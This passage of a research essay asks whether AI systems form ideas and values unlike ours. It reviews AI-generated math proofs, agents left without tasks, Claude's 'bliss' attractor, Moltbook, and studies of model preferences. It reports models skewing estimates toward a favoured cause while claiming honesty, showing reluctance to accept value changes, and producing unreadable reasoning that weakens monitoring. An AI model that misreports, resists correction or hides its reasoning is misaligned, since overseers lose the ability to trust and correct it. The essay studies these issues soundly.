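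Seven months later, OpenAI (2026) announced a result that was actually new. A model had disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Erdős asked in 1946. A 10 by 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, and other arrangements have more. By August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof had already inspired further work, so at least some of its readers could use it.

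On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 math problems. Zvi (2026) explains in *New Math from OpenAI* that people had picked about 4,000 problems, and the model worked on most of them with a single standard prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

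The best-known result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where a certain function equals zero. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1 and determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The hypothesis states that all of them are on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin sliver at each edge of the strip, which narrows as the strip goes up. The model's 199-page paper rules out zeros beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8.

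The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Even so, the mathematician Frank Calegari called the result one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH" (the full Riemann hypothesis). The method resembles AlphaZero's queen sacrifice in that its components were familiar but experts hadn't thought of combining them.

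Another proof avoids a step that mathematicians had been unable to complete. Since 1970 they have known that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They wanted to show the same for fractions, but nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers in terms of fractions. The model's proof doesn't use such a definition, but it relies on two other results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed.

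The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the papers contain "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could put to many uses once they understood them. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced an AI-generated proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which experts are still assessing. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, regards the proof as largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report.

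Many readers have found the machine-written papers very hard to read. One senior mathematician looked up the paper on a favourite problem of his and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin" (Information Age, *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026). According to Vedomosti, a postdoctoral researcher in London found in October that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his own work, but he did not know whether anybody understood it.

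Some of this is probably bad writing. *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that researchers have found explanations in the manuscripts that make no sense. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems, so readers usually can't see what it tried first or why it changed its approach. Human mathematicians also write obscure papers, which their colleagues sometimes need years to understand. Nothing so far suggests that people will never be able to understand the model's ideas. They look like new combinations of human concepts that people have not had time to absorb.

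### What a formal check establishes

Forty-two percent of OpenAI's results came with complete formal proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. If a proof passes, its conclusion follows from the axioms, even if nobody sees why.

Writing proofs in Lean also limits how alien a system's ideas can be. The system must define every new term using terms that Lean already has, so nothing in the proof is strictly untranslatable, though a definition could be far too long for anyone to use.

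People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This is easy for the result on the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. A mathematician can check those lines and leave the other 199 pages to the computer. By 10 October, however, Leech and colleagues could find nobody who had confirmed that the formal statements across the whole release matched the original problems.

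A formal proof may also differ from the paper that comes with it. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the formal proof, written in Lean, did not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who read the paper to learn why the computer had accepted the result could therefore have been studying a different argument.

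### Beyond games and proofs

AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, but nobody can simulate a hospital or an economy that well. A system that learns about either has to rely on human records, which would pull its concepts towards ours, or on its own experiments, which are slow and sometimes dangerous. According to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, games remain a rare case where strategies discovered by machines have changed how people solve problems.

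A machine's ideas could also differ more from ours outside chess. AlphaZero and human players see the same board, but a machine studying the weather or the human body might not observe the same things people do. McGrath's finding that AlphaZero rediscovered human concepts is therefore only modest evidence about what such a machine would do.

People would also find it harder to judge the machine's ideas by results where success has no exact definition. In chess they can play a strange move and see who wins, and in mathematics they can check a proof with Lean, but nobody has an exact definition of a well-run hospital. If a machine proposed a reorganisation that no doctor could understand, the hospital could measure waiting times and deaths for a year and still miss effects it had not thought to measure.

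## What language-model agents do when left to themselves

People gave AlphaZero the goal of winning at chess and picked the problems for OpenAI's mathematical model. A more direct test of premise 2 is to give a system no task and see what it does. Researchers have tried this with language models running alone, in pairs and on a social network with millions of accounts. These experiments remove the goals that people usually set, but the models had all learned from human writing.

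### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from four companies as agents, each in a loop. The agent ended each cycle by writing a note to itself, which it read at the start of the next. Its only tools let it store memories and send messages to a human operator, who mostly just replied. Its instructions included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

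| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Wrote philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One of the o3 agents studied how ant colonies find good routes by leaving scent trails, a method that has inspired a family of search programs. It proposed adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes and wrote a program to test this. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the steps in its notes and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong, and switched to vaguer predictions. An Opus agent reflected on its own identity using the Ship of Theseus, Gödel's theorems and chaos theory.

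None of these ideas is very different from ours. The repellent scent, which the o3 agent called a new idea, combines ant-inspired search with the penalties used in reinforcement learning, both of which people invented. The philosophical agents coined terms such as "cognitive parallax" and "memory topology", which are unusual pairings of ordinary words. Szeider considers training on human text the most plausible explanation for all three patterns, and does not claim that the agents were self-aware. When he asked the models to rate the agents' conscious experience from 1 to 10, GPT-5 gave its own runs a 1 and Gemini gave its own runs an 8.3. The same run could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it.

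The instructions were also less neutral than "do what you want" suggests. They described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and as existing in cycles, which was likely to prompt it to think about its own situation. The operator had some influence too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the point was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free, and the agent then chose emergence as its first subject.

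The choice of model clearly mattered, since GPT-5 and o3 always gave themselves projects and Opus never did. But Szeider used only one set of instructions, so the study can't show how much different instructions would have changed the agents' behavior. He also had the models choose their words with little or no randomness, which tends to make repeated runs more alike, although Grok 4 still produced all three patterns. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. That is mildly reassuring, but the agents could only take notes and send messages, so they had few ways to misbehave.

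In a second experiment, described in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a much smaller model read and write files and told it to set its own tasks. Over several runs, the tasks it set itself were to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for special kinds of number. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. The agent looked around its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, it set itself the same task again.

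### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic ran a similar test for its 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model. The company connected two copies of the model, gave them an opening such as "You have complete freedom", and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90 to 100 percent of conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and most conversations reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emojis or blank space in place of sentences. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

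Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that conversations tended to settle into from many starting points. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 percent of safety tests in which the model had a specific task or role, including harmful ones. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. Kyle Fish, the Anthropic researcher who set up the experiments, said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that reading the transcripts was "quite startling". The model surprised its makers even though the spiritual ideas it expressed were familiar ones, so a system can be hard to predict without having ideas very different from ours.

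In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander compares the conversations to an image program copying a picture, then copying the copy, and so on. A slight bias in each copy builds up until the picture is a caricature. Claude may likewise answer each message in a slightly warmer tone than the one it received. If every reply were 10 percent more effusive than the last, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes this explanation and another, in which the AI assistant is a fictional character that its makers never fully specified. Without a person to respond to, the model might fall back on the habits its training reinforced most. The explanations are compatible, and Ko and Geiping still regard the phenomenon as poorly understood.

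The result depended heavily on whether the copies could stop. When Anthropic let them stop whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual talk began. So the bliss may partly result from making this model keep talking after it has finished a conversation.

How the conversations ended also depended on the model. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the test with 200 conversations for each of several models. Blissful endings occurred in 32 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations dwindled to an exchange of single emojis. With Mythos Preview, 55 percent ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation wouldn't end. Some pairs began by inventing a small task or question but dropped it within a few turns. Anthropic concluded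 that all the models lacked direction when they had no outside goal.

How a model behaves in conversation also depends on its partner. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. A model debating itself tended to settle into its own characteristic style whatever the topic, even when the two sides had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. When different models debated, each influenced the other's style, but not equally. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

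### Moltbook

Moltbook is a site modelled on Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote, and humans are only supposed to watch. It opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it that March. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage on which the site claimed to have over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. On those figures, nearly half of the agents, if not more, had never written a post.

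Press reports cited in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) described agents writing about their tasks, about "my human", and about how novel it was to have people watching them. In *MoltNet* (2026), Feng, Huang and colleagues followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others, much as people do. This is not surprising, because the models learned from the internet, including decades of human forum discussions. Moltbook was more unequal than human sites, however. According to research summarised in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes.

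It is hard to say how much of this was unsupervised. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop, but many of its agents work for people as assistants or programmers, and an owner can tell an agent what to post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that the agents "may operate autonomously". The site was also insecure. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz, "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control", about an exposed database containing millions of API keys, the codes that agents use to identify themselves. Anyone with an agent's key could presumably post in its name. A post about an agent's inner life might therefore have come from the agent, from an owner who asked for it, or from a stranger with the key, and nobody can tell which from the text. This makes Moltbook much weaker evidence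 than the laboratory experiments, despite its size.

### Different models, similar answers

If models mostly recombine human culture, different models might recombine it in much the same way. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with a maximum of 1. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their 1,250 answers formed two visible groups on a chart, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Two models from the same company answered another request with the same nine-word motto.

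*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is close to zero, but any two metaphors about time are more alike than that because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of answers about time compared it to a river, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

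Neither group collected answers from people, who might also say "river" most of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. The similarity is therefore evidence of what models do by default, and they may be capable of much stranger answers that nobody has prompted them to give.

These findings may be compatible with Szeider's, where each model had its own habits. Ko and Geiping's debates, in which the models started out much alike and grew apart turn by turn, suggest that models may answer a single question similarly but still diverge in a long conversation. So far, though, they have diverged into philosophy, project plans and emojis, all of which people already had.

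### Reasoning that people cannot read

The best candidate for a private language is the text that models write while they work on a problem. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this text to scratch paper. A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass, but it can write down the first step, read it back and use it to work out the second. People can read the text too, which makes it one of the main ways to check what a model is doing. But if reinforcement learning rewards only the right answer, nothing in training requires the text to stay readable.

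Published excerpts of reasoning from OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use words such as "marinade" and "illusions" where they make no ordinary sense. These three models may all have been built from the same base model, in which case they amount to a single example of the habit. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* doubts some readers' view that newer models write more plainly, but concedes that OpenAI has released few recent transcripts. The later GPT-5.3-Codex mixed languages more than earlier models. Apollo, an outside group that tested it, found that 0.55 percent of its reasoning was in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5.

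The odd words may be filler, like "um" in speech, which training never removed because it did no harm. Or they may have taken on a use of their own, so that "marinade" now helps the model reason. Researchers could test this by deleting the words partway through a problem and checking whether the model's answers get worse. A word repeated fifty times in a row is probably filler, but a clipped phrase such as "watchers might check" could easily be a step in the reasoning.

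Even if the words turned out to matter, they might not express anything alien. A doctor's shorthand is unreadable to most patients, but it records ordinary facts about them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) helps to distinguish unreadable text from alien ideas by giving reasoning two independent scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user can follow the text, and coverage measures whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. Reasoning in a language the user can't read could score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage if an expert could translate it and find all the steps. People would still not understand an alien idea after it was translated. Nobody has shown that any of the strange text expresses such an idea. At present the text supports premise 4 much more than premise 3, because it makes models harder to check whether or not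 their ideas are unfamiliar.

### What would change if the system kept learning

The agents in these experiments could add to their notes or their conversation, but their weights stayed fixed. They started with the concepts they had learned in training, and ten cycles or thirty turns left little time to build new ones. A more capable system that updated its own weights as it worked would not have this limit.

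AlphaZero also trained only by playing against itself, but each game ended in a win, a loss or a draw, and training adjusted its weights accordingly. The two copies of Claude that were given complete freedom had nothing to test their statements against and no way to improve. Their slide into repetition and emojis is therefore poor evidence that a self-directed system would stagnate if it could run experiments and learn from the results.

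Such a system would also need to look for things to learn, and present training may not encourage that. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents no task and up to 100 steps to explore each of three environments, then counted how many of the important places, objects and states they found. The openly available models explored little, and reinforcement learning on specific tasks could make agents explore even less. Premise 2 may therefore become less true of agents as companies train them harder on assigned work. But engineers could encourage exploration directly, for example by rewarding agents for learning progress, and Nachkov and colleagues plan to train agents to choose their own tasks.

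Nobody can safely extrapolate from the present experiments to a system that keeps learning. The most common topics and typical endings in transcripts from Anthropic's models changed within about a year, even though the same company trained the models and the kind of prompt stayed the same. If a system that kept learning did drift away from human subjects, its transcripts might look as strange as a page of spiral emojis, and people would need a way to tell whether it had discovered anything. The most practical check would be to have it make predictions about the world and see whether they came true more often as its notes got stranger.

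## Whether it would reach different conclusions about what matters

People can check a machine's strange claims about the world by seeing whether its predictions come true, but they have no similar test for its claims about what is worth caring about.

A machine's values could come to differ from ours in three ways. Training might give it different values from the start. It might share our values but hold different beliefs, so that it wants different things in practice. For example, if a machine that dislikes suffering as much as we do concludes that shrimp feel intense pain, it will oppose shrimp farming. Or it might start with our values, think about them and revise them. People who found their machine campaigning against shrimp farms would need to know which of these had happened. They could retrain a machine with the wrong values and show new evidence to one with a false belief, but if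 it had revised its values after careful thought, they might have to consider whether it was right. (A new physics that leaves an old goal undefined is a separate problem.)

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the usual reason for thinking that a very intelligent machine could have very strange values. Bostrom claims that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argues that an agent can use this skill to pursue any goal, much as a route planner works equally well whether or not the destination is worth visiting.

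The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and be motivated by it. Hume's view of motivation rules this out, but Bostrom gives three reasons why the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override the moral belief. It might be extremely intelligent yet never acquire the belief. Or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

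Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could be brilliant at planning either way. Similarly, even if every fully rational agent would recognise moral truths and obey them, a machine might be very good at planning but lack whatever else full rationality requires.

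This makes the thesis hard to refute, but it also limits the thesis to claims about which minds are possible, rather than which ones people are likely to build. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, argues that people confuse the first kind of claim with the second and so overestimate the chance of hostile AI.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reconstruct the standard argument for AI risk as follows.

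- **Singularity claim:** people may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
- **Orthogonality thesis:** an agent could have any goals, however intelligent it was.
- **Conclusion:** a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.

"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" accepts both premises of the argument that AI is an existential risk, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the kind people have, and a superintelligent machine would have much more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has been given. The argument is therefore invalid, because the meaning of "intelligence" changes between its premises.

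The argument would be valid if "intelligence" meant the same thing throughout, but Müller and Cannon think one premise then becomes doubtful.

| Meaning used throughout | Singularity claim | Orthogonality thesis |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | True | Doubtful, because such a machine could question its goals |
| Instrumental intelligence | Doubtful, because such a machine would stay within its task | True |

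People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes they change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, might decide that it was a waste of a life. If a machine had general intelligence and far exceeded people in every domain, it should be able to do the same.

Now suppose it means instrumental intelligence. Chess and Go programs are already superhuman in this sense within their games, but they aren't dangerous because they have no information about the world outside. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to consider more than the board and realise, for example, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. But people who consider more than the game can also see that winning isn't everything, as when an adult lets a child win at chess. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think of robbing a bank could not also think that some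 things matter more than winning at Go. They suspect it is arbitrary to assume that the machine could have the first thought but not the second.

They do not conclude that AI is safe, because a machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do a great deal of damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about its final goal, but asks what standard it would use to judge that goal. Suppose a machine that wants to maximise paperclips wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It would judge each goal only by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its current goal will almost always result in more, so careful thought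 would lead it to keep that goal.

There are exceptions in which an agent serves its current goal by changing it. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless a paperclip maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine also offers to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the maximiser agrees. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals.

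Häggström also answers the charge of arbitrariness. The Go program can consider the thought that killing all humans would be bad, but whether it accepts this thought depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the thought is false, and an intelligent machine will reject it as it would any other false claim. If "bad" means "causes more suffering", the machine can accept that the thought is true and still not care.

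This reply seems good for the Go program. Robbing the bank would help it win and sparing people would not, so the distinction between the two thoughts is not arbitrary. But the reply assumes that the machine has a single, stable final goal by which it judges everything else. Häggström admits that this is somewhat circular, since the existence of such goals is part of the theory he is defending.

He also points out that people, by contrast, don't know exactly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out different ones. Today's language models may be more like people than like the paperclip maximiser, because nobody writes a final goal into them. Suppose a medical chatbot has learned to value both honesty and comforting its patients. When the two conflict, neither is the obvious standard for judging the other, and thinking about the conflict could change how much weight the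 chatbot gives to each. Müller and Cannon note that people often reflect on their goals for this reason.

So Häggström is probably right about a machine with one clear goal, and Müller and Cannon may be right about a machine with a jumble of values. Müller and Cannon intend their objection to weaken the case for AI risk, but it partly supports premise 3, because a machine that can question its goals might come to value things nobody trained it to value.

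### Would reflection bring minds together?

If machines did reflect on their values, they might all reach the same conclusions. Immanuel Kant thought that more rational beings would understand morality better and be more strongly motivated to act on it, but David Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon cite David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity for the contrast. If Kant was right, a superintelligent machine might have better values than we do, differing from ours wherever ours were mistaken. On Hume's view, intelligence would only help the machine get whatever it already wanted.

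According to Häggström, the Kantian hope can be fulfilled only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and anyone who knows them is compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. If only the last part were false, for example, a machine could understand ethics perfectly and still pursue an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips. Likewise, even if human values were natural abstractions that any mind would learn to recognise, a machine could recognise them without sharing them.

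The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2009 that what a person has reason to do depends on what they already value. On her view, there could be "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with bizarre values who are making no mistake. Reflection might remove the contradictions from each mind, but minds that began with different values could still disagree widely about what matters.

Parfit's man is less coherent than he first seems, because in Parfit's description he minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he might pay £100 to move a painful operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday he would pay another £100 to move it back. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's observation that the man's earlier and later selves would effectively be at war. Someone who noticed this pattern would have a reason to do something about it. But a person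 who wanted to count sand every day would have no such conflict, so consistency rules out some strange values but not others.

Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures a machine's goal moving through a space of possible goals as the machine reflects. The orthogonality thesis suggests that the goal could settle almost anywhere, while the Tall Order suggests that it would always settle in the same place. Between these extremes, it might settle in one of a few places, depending on where it started. Engineers would then need to find out which of these final goals were good and give the machine a starting goal that would lead to one of them.

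Nobody knows how many different sets of moral conclusions reasoning minds could settle on. People in many countries have come to reject slavery, which might be a sign that reason leads minds to the same conclusions. But this agreement is weak evidence about what a machine would conclude, because people have similar brains and influence one another.

### Strange preferences from training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a machine could end up with very strange values without any moral reflection, because of how training works. They compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants. It gave people desires that used to have that effect, such as a taste for sweet food, rather than a desire to have as many descendants as possible. People now eat sweeteners with almost no calories and use contraception.

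Training likewise rewards a machine's behaviour, and many different preferences could lead to the same behaviour. Suppose engineers reward a chatbot when users say they are satisfied. It might come to value users' welfare, high ratings or the word "thanks". All three would earn similar scores in training, just as green and grue fit the same emeralds. But if the chatbot became powerful enough to get whatever it wanted, it might help people, take over the rating system or fill data centres with programs that print "thanks", depending on which it valued. Yudkowsky and Soares think almost none of the preferences a powerful machine might acquire this way would be good for us.

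The main criticism of the comparison with evolution is that engineers have far more control. Evolution had no aim and could not foresee contraception. Engineers can choose what a network learns from, test it in unusual situations and adjust its weights when they dislike the results. Breeding dogs may be a better comparison, since breeders wanted friendly animals and mostly got them. Language models also begin by learning from human writing, which is full of human values.

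Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that engineers can correct only the faults they notice, and that a machine might behave well in every test for reasons that would no longer apply once it had more power. The analogy with evolution shows that training for one thing can produce a desire for another, but it is much less useful for estimating how far the two would differ when the trainers are watching and can intervene. Anthropic had not trained for the spiritual conversations between copies of Claude, but the habit was recognisably human.

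### What language models seem to prefer

It is not obvious that present language models have values at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether their choices are at least consistent. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a model in which each outcome $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ and some random variation $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

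$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two average values, scaled by how much the values vary, and the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ converts $d$ into a probability. If the parrot's average value is 1 higher than another outcome's and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the parrot about 84 percent of the time.

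Larger models fitted this pattern better, and their choices were less often contradictory, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Random choices among three things would form a circle like this a quarter of the time, but the largest models' choices did so less than 1 percent of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. In their answers to questions, larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values, though Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show models actively resisting such changes. More reassuringly, larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion.

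The values of larger models were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same data, though a Kantian might hope it was a sign that better reasoners approach the moral truth.

Other researchers doubt that these tests measure anything so stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models an opinion survey. Listing the possible answers in reverse order, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people's answers in different countries. They also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not hold up once a model could say it was indifferent between two outcomes.

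*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values 24 models said they held with the choices they made in moral dilemmas. When models always had to pick a side, the two often matched poorly. For one large Llama model, the correlation was about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about its values. When models could also give those answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made so few definite choices. This does not show that they have no values, since "it depends" is often a sensible answer to a moral dilemma.

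How much a model values one thing over another can also depend on the task it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, some made with no context and others while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed much the same, but their exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region were worth one in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. If GPT-4o's exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life changed that much, it could become four or twenty-five.

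Exchange rates are fragile partly because of how researchers calculate them. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of $N$ lives grows with the logarithm of $N$:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

If $a$ is 1 for two countries and their values of $b$ differ by 2.3, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. Raising the difference to 3.2 makes the rate about 25 to 1. A fairly small difference in preference can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate, so such a rate is much weaker evidence of a settled value than the broad ordering is.

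Models' preferences about money may be steadier. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies how models choose investments, and its findings broadly support treating them as agents with stable preferences. Training could also bring one model's risk tolerance close to a chosen target. This suggests that engineers can deliberately adjust some preferences, which counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, although financial risk tolerance is a narrow kind of preference.

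A model's preferences can also influence its answers on other subjects. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how many spots there are on all the world's giraffes, and told them that the answer would decide whether a donation went to a good cause or a bad one. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million and revising the figure down to 36 million, while insisting that its estimate was honest. Qwen models were more open about aiming for an answer that would help the good cause. In another test, Claude models rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst if the user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

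Betley and colleagues say many of these biases were small, and they do not claim the models pursue the same values everywhere. The values are familiar, since many people favour good causes and their own employer. None of these studies tested what would happen if a model reflected on its values for a long time and could change them, so they provide little evidence about where such reflection would lead.

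### When the machine is right

A machine whose moral views differ from ours may be right, though people usually assume it has gone wrong. If engineers in 1750 had trained a machine on the opinions of a slave-owning society and it had concluded that slavery was an abomination, they would probably have called this a malfunction and retrained it. Any method that guaranteed agreement between machines and their makers would have removed that correct conclusion.

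A correct conclusion could also be terrible for us. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which pleasure is the only thing that matters morally. The best use of matter would then be "hedonium", whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so a machine that acted on this would kill us all and reuse the material. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction, perhaps without harm to anyone, would be the best outcome. They say that if this were true, "risk" would hardly be the right word for extinction.

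Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, becomes hedonium, matter organized to produce pleasure. But people could arrange this only if they still controlled the machine's values. A machine compelled to do whatever produced the most pleasure would convert the Milky Way too.

In practice, people would not know whether they were dealing with the machine that recognized slavery was wrong or with one that had picked up a strange preference in training, since both would disagree with their makers and might offer clever arguments. This is a reason to want a machine that argues for its conclusions but doesn't impose them. If such a machine is right, people can still come round to its view, whereas a machine that acts on a mistake might leave nobody to correct it. But waiting for people to agree can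 also do harm, as in the 1750 example, where slaves would have remained enslaved in the meantime.

Letting the machine argue its case is also safe only if people can judge the arguments. A very persuasive machine could win support for a false conclusion as easily as for a true one. And if it skewed its estimates as Claude did with the giraffes, people could check every step of its moral reasoning and still be misled by those estimates.

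## How unfamiliar ideas could lead to harm

A machine with goals that people approve of could still harm them because its concepts differ from theirs. It might lack the concepts they use in their instructions, or its goal might stop making sense when it learns more about the world. It might have options that people cannot evaluate. It might also answer their questions with whatever they would have believed anyway. Ideas that are merely unfamiliar could cause all of these problems except the third, which depends on ideas beyond human grasp.

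### Instructions that do not carry over

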